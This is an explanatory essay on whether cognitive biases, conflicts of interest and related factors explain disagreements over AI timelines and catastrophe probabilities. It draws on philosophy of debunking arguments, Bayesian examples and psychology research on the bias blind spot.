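# Does cognitive bias explain why people disagree about AI forecasts?

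## What does it mean to explain an AI forecast by bias?

Bias attribution means explaining someone's forecast by a bias, usually to give the forecast less weight. In psychology, a bias is a systematic tendency to err in one direction. Bias attribution is common in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers, company heads and commentators disagree about how fast the technology will advance and how dangerous it will be. Critics often say that people who expect a catastrophe have been swayed by vivid stories, and that people who expect none are in denial or have salaries that depend on not seeing the danger.

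Some of the disputed forecasts are timelines, which predict when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of that prediction. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that such systems could be one or two years away, or considerably further. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects AI that can match the staff of an AI lab sometime in 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, defend a much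 slower view.

Others are probabilities of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. People in the field call this number p(doom). Morris (2026), in *VET*, gives well-known values of nearly 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 10%, 20% or even 50% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, depending on the interview. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Wennerberg. At the other end, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the end of humanity "complete nonsense" in an interview for Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). "Concerned" refers to people who give a high probability to an existential catastrophe from AI this century, and "sceptical" to people who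 give a low one.

Timelines and p(doom) can vary independently. Morris sorts American talk about AI into four narratives (Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy). Believers in Hype and Doom agree that AI is powerful and advancing fast, but disagree about whether that is good news. So a short timeline does not by itself make anyone concerned, and explaining why somebody's timeline is short may not explain their p(doom).

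Studies of AI forecasts often compare superforecasters with domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists who may know little about machine learning but have a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on world events up to about two years ahead. The name comes from the tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run in the 2010s. Study organisers recruit domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record, and some may never have checked how accurate their predictions were. Neither group has a record on questions about the year 2100.

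### Charges against the concerned

The comparison between AI forecasts and apocalyptic religion dates back to at least 2008, when James Hughes gave a talk titled "Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases" at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford. He offered a typology of millennial beliefs, which recur across cultures and hold that the world will soon end or be transformed.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a much fuller version in a Zagreb talk in October 2016, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He called belief in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) a form of religion in which the believers build their own god. He also accused them of grandiosity, because they multiply enormous numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities. Finally, he described something close to groupthink (the pressure to agree within a group), saying that people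 gain more credibility among enthusiasts when their ideas are more outlandish.

Cegłowski was unusually open about why the traits of people making a forecast should count in judging it. In his example, strangers in funny robes come to the door and argue, irrefutably, that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. Someone who takes the "inside view" weighs their arguments and may well be convinced. Someone who takes the "outside view" looks at the robes and the remote compound and concludes that these people belong to a cult. The same talk also includes nearly a dozen arguments about intelligence itself, among them that nobody can define it well enough to know whether anyone could maximise it.

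Another common explanation is the influence of science fiction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *AI Will Save the World*, dismissed the idea of robots that spring to life and murder everyone "like you see in the movies". He also placed people who hold such fears in "apocalypse cults", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Jensen Huang gave several explanations during 2026. In January he blamed a "science fiction narrative" and called the intentions of the people behind it "deeply conflicted", in remarks that Windows Central connected with Amodei's forecasts of job losses. In May he blamed chief executives who "adopt a God complex", as Ma (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*. In July he again blamed science fiction, along with companies that hope for regulation to their advantage.

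Amodei has himself accused others of thinking religiously about AI risks. In his January 2026 essay, he warned against "doomerism", meaning thinking about these risks "in a quasi-religious way", and complained that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. Amodei considers the danger real, so people who are worried about AI can also use this accusation to distinguish themselves from those who worry more.

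Neither Andreessen nor Huang names a psychological mechanism, but the science-fiction charge depends on one. The obvious candidate is availability, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, gives the textbook example. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people guess the opposite because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park". In an early study of how people judge risks, participants said that accidents kill as many people as disease, but disease kills about sixteen times as many. On this account, if films about murderous machines are easy to recall, murderous machines will seem likely.

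### Charges against the sceptical

Yudkowsky used availability to argue the opposite, that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody can recall one. He compares them to residents of flood plains, who refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised and treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. This is popularly called normalcy bias, the expectation that things will go on much as they always have.

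Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter lists many reasons why people might do nothing about a real existential risk. They may be overconfident. They may find extinction so unpleasant that they look harder for arguments that it won't happen than for arguments that it will. They may also take their cue from one another, as subjects did in an experiment by Latané and Darley. When smoke came under the door of a room, 75% of the people who were alone reported it, but only 10% did when they sat with two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore it.

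Yudkowsky suggests that movies lead people to underestimate catastrophic risks, because in movies the world ends up being saved. Andreessen and Huang blame movies for making people overestimate the risk from AI.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) turned this practice into a method in *AI Risk Skepticism*, classifying sceptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". This classification assumes that the thinking is mistaken, although they also reply to many of the arguments. The faults they find include a lack of imagination and a misplaced confidence that people will adapt to AI because they adapted to earlier changes. Critics often call the second fault anchoring on the past, though anchoring in its strict sense means staying too close to a starting figure.

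Since 2025, the most common charge has been that sceptics fail to grasp exponential growth. In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who earlier worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, compared talk of an AI bubble with the early weeks of Covid-19, when by his account politicians and journalists missed what the trend already made obvious (quoted in PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*). In 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* called this failure "exponential blindness" and likened the sceptics to people who ignore a tsunami warning because they trust their high-rise.

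Bentham's Bulldog's *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* says that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about twice a year. Ten years at that rate would bring twenty doublings, an increase of a little over a millionfold. A person who pictures linear growth will badly underestimate AI progress if the doubling continues, but a sceptic can understand compound growth perfectly well and still expect it to stop.

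People also attribute forecasts to salary, usually by quoting the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Huang is easy to accuse of this because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies depend on. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive, though they promise in their introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics".

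### Bias, noise, ignorance, interest and dishonesty

Several of these charges are not charges of bias at all, and it helps to keep the alternatives apart.

Bias pushes errors to one side. For example, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the *World Energy Outlook*, an official annual forecast, predicts every year that the growth of solar power will level off, and every year it doesn't. Noise scatters errors in no particular direction. If Hinton learned nothing new between the interviews in which he gave 10%, 20% and 50%, the spread is noise, and a listener can't tell from it whether his typical answer is too high or too low.

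Ignorance is a lack of information. Physicists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen because of a reaction in lithium-7 that they had not considered. Examining themselves for bias would not have revealed that reaction.

Someone has a conflict of interest when their situation lets them gain from others accepting a certain conclusion. In Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives the standard example of a drug company studying its own drug. The company may still report the truth. The party with a stake may also be better informed, a complication Alexander admits he cannot resolve. Amodei stands to gain a great deal if people believe AI is powerful, but he also sees new models being developed inside Anthropic, which most of his critics cannot.

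Dishonesty means asserting what one does not believe. The technology critic Paris Marx comes close to alleging it when he calls apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" intended to hype AI companies' products. Wennerberg, who reports the remark, presumes instead that safety researchers mean what they say. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, also thinks it would be wrong to dismiss believers in imminent superintelligence as charlatans. In his essay, Andreessen divides the people who campaign for AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules. Only the Baptists could be biased about the danger, since he describes the Bootleggers as cynics.

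In motivated reasoning, a person's thinking is steered by the conclusion they want to reach and not only by the evidence. It is easy to confuse with dishonesty, but the person is sincere. People can also see it in their own side. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, a writer worried about AI risk attributes it to the people who work on that risk, and suggests that it largely explains why smart people who care about the truth keep disagreeing.

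### Three claims in one sentence

Alexander compresses the whole practice into a single line: bias is probably the only reason anyone holds a given view, so those who hold it can be ignored. The line runs together three claims:

- the opponent has the bias;
- the bias produced the forecast;
- the forecast therefore deserves less weight.

Each could be true while the next is false. The Foundation for American Innovation presents one case as an amusing example of exponential blindness. Early in 2026, a team at the University of Pennsylvania re-examined a graph by METR, a group that measures the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete. The team tried fitting several curves to the data and predicted a slowdown.

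Explaining this forecast by bias raises three separate questions. The first is whether these researchers are blind to exponential growth, which one could investigate by giving them problems about compound growth that have nothing to do with AI. The second is whether that blindness produced their curve. Perhaps it did, but the slowdown might equally have come from the statistics, in which case researchers without the bias would have drawn the same line. The third is how much anyone should rely on the curve. Astral Codex Ten treats it as a prime example of predicting a slowdown too soon, which is a reason to think the forecast was bad but is not evidence about how the forecasters were thinking.

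Cegłowski's argument can be divided into the same parts. Believers in superintelligence may well have religious instincts, as many people do. He would need more evidence to show that those instincts, rather than the arguments in the books they read, led them to their forecasts. He then uses the outside view to advise hesitating before taking the believers seriously.

Most of the published evidence bears on the opening claim, and only loosely. Experiments on word frequencies or smoke-filled rooms show what people in general tend to do. Someone who blames a forecast on bias must also show that the bias affects this particular person, and that it shaped this particular forecast. The second step is especially difficult because the same person can have biases that pull in opposite directions. *Comparative Bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists biases that might make someone think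 existential risk is a large concern alongside those that might make the same person think it is a small one. Its author complains that people seldom ask which set is stronger.

Yudkowsky saw that his material on bias could be misused, and he closes the 2008 chapter by telling readers to refute an opponent's factual errors before diagnosing a psychological one. He writes that anyone who wants the annual probability of an asteroid strike has to study astronomy, though a critic may call a novel about such a strike apocalyptic and naive.

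Some of the people who disagree about AI forecasts also explain their differences without attributing them to bias. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who expect fast progress, call their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic." They expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and they think this would overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about what AI cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor write about rival worldviews and how hard it is to understand one while committed to another.

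## When does a bias justify giving a forecast less weight?

Evidence that a forecaster is biased does not settle how much to believe the forecast. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2015) describes how we reason from bias to lower confidence, which he calls debunking. The reasoning starts from the Bias Premise, that some thinker is biased about a proposition p, and ends with the Debunking Conclusion, that we have reason to put less confidence in what this thinker reports about p. In the AI debate, p might be "AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century", and the thinker might be Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of it, or Jensen Huang, who calls it nonsense.

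Evidence that people are biased is evidence that they are unreliable, and evidence that they are unreliable makes it rational to trust their reports less. Ballantyne thinks the difficult part is finding a good reason to accept the Bias Premise, not drawing this conclusion from it.

The bias has to concern p itself. Even then, the biased person may be right, because Ballantyne uses "bias" to mean a disposition that creates a risk of error but doesn't always lead to it.

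### How much is a biased warning worth?

We can calculate how much to discount a forecast with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a listener puts the probability that some danger is real at 10%, then hears a witness warn about it. The witness would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and the witness warns in 80 of them. The witness also raises false alarms in 180 of the other 900. So 80 of the 260 warnings are true, and the listener should now put the probability at about 31%.

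A biased witness might warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. The same 1,000 cases would then bring 90 true warnings and 540 false alarms, so a warning would raise the probability of danger only from 10% to about 14%. A witness who always warns would give 100 true warnings and 900 false ones, so the probability would stay at 10%.

| Witness | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger after no warning |
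|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% | 3% |
| Biased towards warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
| Always warns | 1 | 1 | 10% | (never happens) |

The weight a warning deserves depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a warning if the danger is real divided by the probability of a warning if it is not. Multiplying the odds of danger before the warning by this ratio gives the odds after it. The ratio is 4 for the unbiased witness, 1.5 for the biased one and 1 for the one who always warns.

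None of these warnings lowers the listener's estimate below 10%. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the witness warned more often when there was no danger than when there was, and a bias towards warning doesn't make anyone do that. So if a reader decides that Yudkowsky would predict doom whatever the facts, they should return to what they believed before hearing his prediction, rather than conclude that AI is safe. Likewise, if a reader decides that Huang would dismiss the danger whatever the facts, his dismissal gives them no evidence either way.

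The last column of the table shows that the probability falls to about 3% if either the biased or the unbiased witness doesn't warn. The result is the same because, with these numbers, both are four times as likely to keep quiet when there is no danger as when there is. In the AI debate, the equivalent would be a safety researcher who announces that the risk is smaller than they thought, or a seller of AI chips who announces that it is larger. Someone who ignored these people because of their biases would miss the most informative things they could say.

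Several biased witnesses can also provide stronger evidence together than one unbiased witness. Four independent warnings from the biased kind of witness would raise the probability from 10% to 36%. But people who work on AI risk often read the same books and know one another, and so do many of their critics. If a single shared influence explains all four warnings, the last three add little evidence.

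Treating a bias as proof that a forecast is false is an example of the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he pictured a snake seizing its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, even though dozing is an unreliable way to do chemistry. Similarly, if everyone who fears AI got the idea from a film, as Marc Andreessen and Huang suggest, we still couldn't infer from that what AI will do. But it is not a fallacy to give less weight to a person's word because of how they came to their view, as the listener does with the biased witness.

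The calculation applies only to a person's word, and forecasters usually offer arguments too. A reader who distrusts Yudkowsky completely can still check whether his premises are true and whether his conclusion follows from them. Bias might still affect which arguments the reader sees. Ballantyne gives the example of a juror who knows that an attorney has looked for experts favourable to one side. The juror may discount their testimony without thinking any of the experts biased. Similarly, a reader of a one-sided case about AI has reason to look for the arguments its author left out, but still has to answer the arguments given.

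### Finding a reason to call someone biased

Ballantyne examines four ways of supporting the Bias Premise. He calls the least promising the Dogmatic Dismissal Strategy. It has four premises:

- our own view of p is correct;
- if it is, anyone who disagrees is mistaken;
- the mistake does not come from missing evidence, lack of ability or a momentary slip;
- a mistake that comes from none of these probably comes from bias.

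Suppose a concerned reader is convinced that AI is very dangerous. Huang says it isn't, even though he is clever, knows the industry and has had years to think about it, so the reader concludes that he must be in denial. A sceptical reader could use the same reasoning to conclude that Geoffrey Hinton must be misled by a science-fiction story. Ballantyne objects that this reasoning could be used to dismiss any opponent, including people we recognise as better judges than ourselves. Anyone who accepted it would never have to change their mind because of a disagreement.

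The Unresponsiveness-to-Compelling-Evidence Strategy requires more. We need reason to think that some body of evidence rationally compels a particular view of p, that our opponent has this evidence but doesn't hold the view, and that bias is the best explanation. Ballantyne takes an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in which some very clever members of the Flat Earth Society know about the photographs taken from space but still believe that the earth is flat. Ballantyne accepts that something has gone wrong with their thinking, and says the same of scientists with oil-industry funding who deny human-caused climate change. He adds that in most of the disagreements we care about, we have no reason to think our evidence is that strong.

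The strategy could work against a few claims about AI. Someone who knew METR's measurements of task length well but insisted that AI had made no progress would resemble the flat-earthers. But a forecast goes beyond the measurements. The University of Pennsylvania team that predicted a slowdown used METR's data, and people can accept all of that data and still disagree about the curve for the next ten years. The evidence does even less to determine the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

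Ballantyne's next strategy starts from an example by the philosopher David Christensen. You are at a contest for high-school musicians and are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat says the opposite, but then you learn that he is Aksel's father.

You can reasonably give the man's opinion less weight because parents are poor judges of their own children's performances, which you would have accepted before anyone played. Giving it less weight because Kirsten really did play better would be dogmatic dismissal again. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen (2011) discusses this requirement to assess an opponent's credentials independently of the reasoning that led us to our own view of the disputed matter.

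A good reason for calling an AI forecaster biased must meet the same requirement. A person with no opinion about AI could agree that Huang's company earns its money from AI chips and that people tend to play down the dangers of what they sell. But to agree that Huang is biased because he ignores an obvious danger, they would first have to decide that the danger exists, which is the matter in dispute.

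Philosophers disagree about the independence requirement. It supports conciliatory views, which hold that we should often become much less confident when we learn that well-informed people disagree with us. *From Independence to Conciliationism*, a critical paper, grants that the requirement is obviously meant to stop people from dismissing a disagreement by begging the question. *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) reports that the conciliatory view has had a largely negative reception, partly because critics think it depends on false principles. But according to Ballantyne, both supporters and opponents of conciliatory views accept that a good reason to think someone is biased can justify discounting what they say.

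The case of Aksel's father illustrates the Biasing-Factor-Attribution Strategy. To infer that an opponent is biased, we need reason to think that some factor tends to bias judgements about p and that this factor applies to them. We must also know of no "enlightening" factor that would counteract it. If Aksel's father were a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students, we could no longer infer that he was biased. Ballantyne adds that we must have searched adequately for an enlightening factor, because otherwise we could remain unaware of one simply by not looking.

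This is the most natural way to argue that money has biased an AI forecast, but each premise raises a difficulty. A critic might claim that running a company that profits from AI biases people's judgement of AI's dangers. Huang and Dario Amodei both run such companies, but Huang dismisses the danger and Amodei thinks it is real. The critic can explain both views by adding, for instance, that Huang fears regulation and Amodei wants his product to seem powerful. But a theory that can explain either forecast gives little reason to expect one rather than the other, so the critic needs evidence for it apart from the two forecasts.

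The next premise, that the factor applies to the person, is easy to support when the factor is money. It is harder to support for factors like a love of apocalyptic stories, which critics often infer from the forecast itself. Someone who wants to discount a company head's forecast also has little incentive to look for enlightening factors, such as a long record of published predictions that came true about as often as the company head said they would.

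The biasing factor must also not apply to the person making the charge. If it does, Ballantyne says, the strategy "will explode in our hands", because it gives us equal reason to distrust ourselves. For example, people on both sides of the AI debate have a personal stake in the answer. Safety researchers are paid to work on a danger that might not exist, and a sudden breakthrough would hurt the reputations of academics known for calling AI overhyped.

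In the remaining approach, the Self-Exculpating Strategy, we assume that one side has made a mistake because of bias and that we are not biased, and conclude that the mistake is the other side's. This requires no theory about the opponent. Ballantyne finds this reasoning in the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who wrote that he thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics and therefore "a better and more neutral perspective" on philosophy and politics. A concerned forecaster might reason that nobody wants the world to end, so their own fear can't be wishful thinking. A sceptical forecaster might reason that they are calm and earn nothing from AI, so the people who are excited or afraid must be the biased ones.

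Ballantyne compares these people to a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. Pilots at that height often suffer from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that makes their judgement unreliable while leaving them feeling that they are thinking well. The physiologist J. S. Haldane, who had himself shut in a steel chamber to study the effect, reported that he had always been confident of his sanity and realised only afterwards that he could not have been sane. A pilot who knows about hypoxia should distrust her calculation of her remaining fuel. Repeating the calculation won't help, and she needs something like an oxygen detector instead.

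People usually see more bias in others than in themselves, so someone who feels unbiased may still be biased. Rereading one's own arguments and finding them convincing doesn't rule this out, because the same bias can affect the rereading. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's first judgement, but Ballantyne cites evidence that this can backfire and leave people surer that they were right. For short-range AI forecasts, a track record scored by someone else could provide an independent check, but nobody has such a record for existential catastrophes.

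Ballantyne thinks debunking sometimes works, as it does against Aksel's father, but that good reasons for the Bias Premise are much rarer than accusations of bias. So he thinks people can dismiss fewer of their opponents than they would like and should be less confident in their controversial views. Applied to AI, this would make those who are sure of catastrophe and those who are sure of safety a little less sure.

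### Can the forecast itself be evidence of bias?

In *Bias* (2022), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly defends something close to the reasoning that Christensen wants to rule out. He argues that rationality often requires us to believe that people who disagree with us are biased, even if we know nothing about their psychology or why they hold their views.

The argument depends on Kelly's account of what bias is. According to a review in Public Discourse, Kelly thinks that bias involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. The review also repeats his analogy of a devout student who believes the doctrines of his own religion but won't say that followers of other religions are wrong. This position is unstable because as long as the student believes his own doctrines, he is bound to think that people who hold incompatible ones are mistaken. If their mistakes also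 all lie in one direction, they depart systematically from the truth, which makes them biased on Kelly's account.

Suppose that one forecaster expects AI to advance slowly and another expects it to advance quickly. They disagree about programming, science, robots and jobs, and the second always gives the earlier date. Each must think that the other keeps making the same kind of mistake, and can think so without knowing whether films or salaries influenced the other's forecasts. Kelly's article *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* uses this feature of his account to explain why people who are accused of bias so often reply that the accuser is the biased one.

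People can err in one direction without being biased in the ordinary sense. People who thought that the sun went round the earth were following the evidence they had. A forecaster whose dates are all too late may not know about some recent advance, and the remedy would be to tell them about it.

Kelly is right, though, that what people say can be evidence about whether they are biased. Suppose the listener in the earlier calculation thinks the speaker is equally likely to be the unbiased witness or the biased one. Hearing a warning raises the listener's probability of danger from 10% to 19%. It also raises the probability that the witness is the biased one from 50% to 71%, because the biased witness gives more false alarms and the listener thought the danger unlikely to begin with. A listener who started out 90% sure of the danger would put the probability of bias at only 54% after the same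 warning. So a sceptical listener can reasonably suspect more bias in a warning than a concerned listener does.

But the first listener's probability of danger has still risen, to 19%, and that figure already allows for the suspicion of bias. If the listener now discounts the same warning again because the witness is probably biased, the probability falls to 17%. The second discount counts the listener's original doubt about the danger twice. Someone who calls a forecaster biased only because the forecast seems wrong can't then use that bias as a further reason to reject the forecast.

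Critics have also questioned whether Kelly's view can justify anyone in keeping a belief when others disagree. On his account, people who are actually unbiased can rely on that fact to conclude that their opponent is biased. Kelly defends this by arguing that some question-begging reasoning is permissible, and that some conclusions may be justified for people in good circumstances but not for people in bad ones. Matheson (2024), in *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question*, finds significant obstacles to both defences.

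Jonathan Matheson also thinks Kelly fails to take a certain intuition seriously. Many philosophers feel that if an evil demon deceived someone about everything but gave them experiences exactly like ours, their beliefs would be as reasonable as ours, although false. If that is right, a biased forecaster may be as reasonable as an unbiased one in calling the other side biased, provided everything looks the same to both.

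In his reply, *Bias Defended* (2024), Kelly stands by his account of how accusations of bias work in disagreements. He also maintains that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to resist the doubts that disagreement raises. In a later exchange with other critics, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), he notes that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research.

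Even if Kelly is right about the unbiased believer, that may not help anyone settle the dispute about AI. Concerned and sceptical forecasters both think they are the unbiased ones, so a bystander deciding whom to believe still needs a reason that doesn't already assume which side is right.

### When the person with a stake knows more

A conflict of interest seems like a good reason to give a forecast less weight. In his Slate Star Codex post, Scott Alexander tests this idea with eight imagined debates, each between two people, one of whom has more at stake. In three of them, a plumber and a teacher debate a pay cut for teachers, a scientist and a tobacco executive debate whether cigarettes are dangerous, and King Edward and a Jew debate whether to expel all Jews from England.

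By the dictionary definition, the teacher, the executive and the Jewish person should be the more biased in each pair. Most readers will readily discount the executive's view, but it would be appalling to discount the Jewish person's. The person with more at stake may also know more. Alexander has no principle for weighing that knowledge against the bias, so he expects people to decide in whatever way suits them. For example, a reader worried about AI can cite Amodei as an insider and dismiss Huang because he sells chips, and a sceptical reader can do the reverse.

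Unlike an AI forecast, the expulsion debate is about what the king should do, and the harm to the Jews is itself a reason against expelling them. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a question of fact, like whether cigarettes are dangerous, so having a stake in it gives a person no special authority unless the stake comes with information.

A biased insider's warning can still be stronger evidence than an unbiased outsider's if the insider knows much more. Suppose the insider would warn with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not, while the outsider would warn with probability 0.6 if it were real and 0.4 if it were not. For a listener who initially thinks the danger is 10% likely to be real, the insider's warning raises that probability to 26%, and the outsider's raises it only to 14%. Nobody has measured these probabilities for Amodei or his critics. The example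 shows only that knowing an insider is biased isn't enough to decide whether to prefer the outsider.

Alexander thinks a charge of bias is fair in a few circumstances. One is when people learn something new from it, such as who carried out a drug study. Nearly everyone who follows AI knows that Nvidia sells chips, and most of Huang's listeners have probably allowed for it already. Another circumstance is when the critic can measure the bias, since either side can easily name one. In Alexander's example, supporters of colonising the moon could be accused of watching too much science fiction, and opponents of being Luddites.

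Alexander is more hopeful about people who look for biases in themselves, because they know more about what has influenced them and are less tempted to invent something. He suspects that he is biased against communism because many of the communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads more communist books and looks for good communist arguments. Forecasters who suspect that they are in denial about AI, or that they enjoy the drama, could likewise read the other side's best work.

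Alexander says a charge of bias is also fair when there is an unbiased alternative. Someone who distrusts drug companies' studies can turn to laboratories with no link to the industry. For AI forecasts, the nearest equivalent may be superforecasters with no career in AI, though they may lack the insiders' knowledge.

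## How well do people detect bias in those who disagree with them?

Accusations of bias in the AI debate mostly come from opponents, so their value depends on how well people can detect bias in those who disagree with them. Psychologists have done more work on a related question, whether people see more bias in others than in themselves. People usually do, a tendency called the bias blind spot.

### The bias blind spot

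*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reported the first experiments on whether people see themselves as less biased than others. In one, 24 Stanford psychology students read short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances. The descriptions used neutral words like "tendency" and "effect". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75.

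Stanford students might be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 other students to compare themselves with their classmates. They rated themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, a smaller gap than before. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport also thought they were less prone to these biases than the other people travelling that day.

Another experiment tested whether people would admit to a bias they had just shown. Ninety-one Stanford students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how they thought they would score on the most objective measures available. Only 24% of the 79 said they would score less favourably than they had rated themselves, while 63%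 said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

Some of these students were better than average. Pronin and colleagues assumed that half of the original 91 could be, or at most 46. But 60 of the 79 denied having flattered themselves, so at least 14 must have been wrong, though the experiment can't show which ones.

Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, developed a questionnaire to measure the size of a person's blind spot. It describes 14 biases, and people rate how prone they and the average American are to each, from 1 to 7. The 661 American online workers who took it rated the average American 1.48 points higher than themselves on average. About 85% rated themselves clearly less biased than the average American, and only one person rated themselves clearly more biased.

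When 100 of these workers took six sets of decision-making tests, those with large blind spots did neither better nor worse than the others. So we can infer little about how well someone reasons from their belief that they are unusually unbiased.

Intelligence doesn't seem to offer much protection against the bias blind spot either. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people who did better on measures of thinking ability had larger blind spots, although they were generally no less prone to the biases themselves. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes that study and reports a similar but weak relationship in two new experiments. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking tended to have slightly smaller blind spots. Both sides of the AI debate include very clever people, some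 of whom know the research on bias well, but that gives an outsider little reason to trust their opinion of their own objectivity.

People with larger blind spots also tend to give less weight to advice. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to guess the weights of 30 household objects, showed them another person's guess and let them change their answers. People with fairly small blind spots moved their answers about 22% of the way towards the other guess, and people with fairly large ones moved theirs about 16%. In another experiment with 297 people, a short article about a common error of judgement did less to reduce that error in readers with larger blind spots.

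### Introspection and naive realism

Pronin and her colleagues have proposed two main explanations for the blind spot, besides the wish to think well of oneself. One is that people trust introspection too much. They judge their own bias by looking for biased thoughts or motives, but they judge other people's bias by what those people do. Since most biases work unconsciously, people who look inward find no sign of bias and conclude that they are objective.

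In *The Introspection Illusion*, Pronin (2009) describes a test of this idea that she ran with Matthew Kugler. Volunteers took what they believed was a test of social intelligence, and the experimenters told all of them they had done badly. The volunteers then thought aloud about whether the test was valid and said how much their low score might have biased their opinion. Observers saw each volunteer's score and opinion, and half of them also heard a recording of the volunteer's thoughts.

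Observers saw more bias in volunteers who were harsher about the test, with a correlation of 0.48 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The volunteers' ratings of their own bias were not significantly related to how harsh they had been. Observers who heard the recordings saw as much bias as those who didn't, even though only 3 of the 27 volunteers had shown any awareness that they might be biased.

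In another experiment, students at an elite American university read about a plan to deduct 20% from the scores of applicants from the Northeast. Northeastern students found this irritating and took their irritation as a sign that they might be biased. But when the experimenter mentioned that the questionnaire's purple paper had been annoying people, they rated themselves as less biased, because they could blame the paper for their irritation.

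Pronin and Kugler also found that the blind spot disappeared among students who had first read an article about the limits of introspection. However, admitting to a bias is easier than correcting it. In *I AM Being Fair*, participants learned that liking someone can distort judgements about a conflict and were told to correct for this, but failed to.

The other explanation is naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it really is. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) explain in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* how it leads people to accuse others of bias. If I believe I see an issue as it is, I expect other reasonable people with the same information to agree with me. When someone disagrees, I may first suppose that they lack information. If I learn that they have it and still disagree, I conclude that something is distorting their view. This is close to what Ballantyne calls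 dogmatic dismissal, except that people may do it without noticing that they are making an argument.

People sometimes admit that personal experience has influenced their own side's views, but they regard that influence as enlightening, according to *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006). An employee of an AI company might likewise think that working there has taught them how fast AI is advancing, while a critic might think it has made them believe the company's publicity.

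### Could the wording of the surveys explain the blind spot?

Mandel and colleagues suspect that much of the effect comes from how psychologists ask about it. In a typical survey, researchers tell participants that people show a certain tendency, then ask how strongly the average person shows it and how strongly they show it themselves. Participants who say the average person shows it strongly may only be repeating what the researchers just told them. They are freer when they rate themselves.

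In two online experiments with 1,057 Americans and Canadians, Mandel and colleagues found a blind spot for all 18 biases they asked about. As expected if their explanation was right, ratings of other people varied less than ratings of oneself, and most were above the middle of the scale. In the first experiment, 74% of participants gave other people an average rating above the midpoint, but only 50% gave themselves one.

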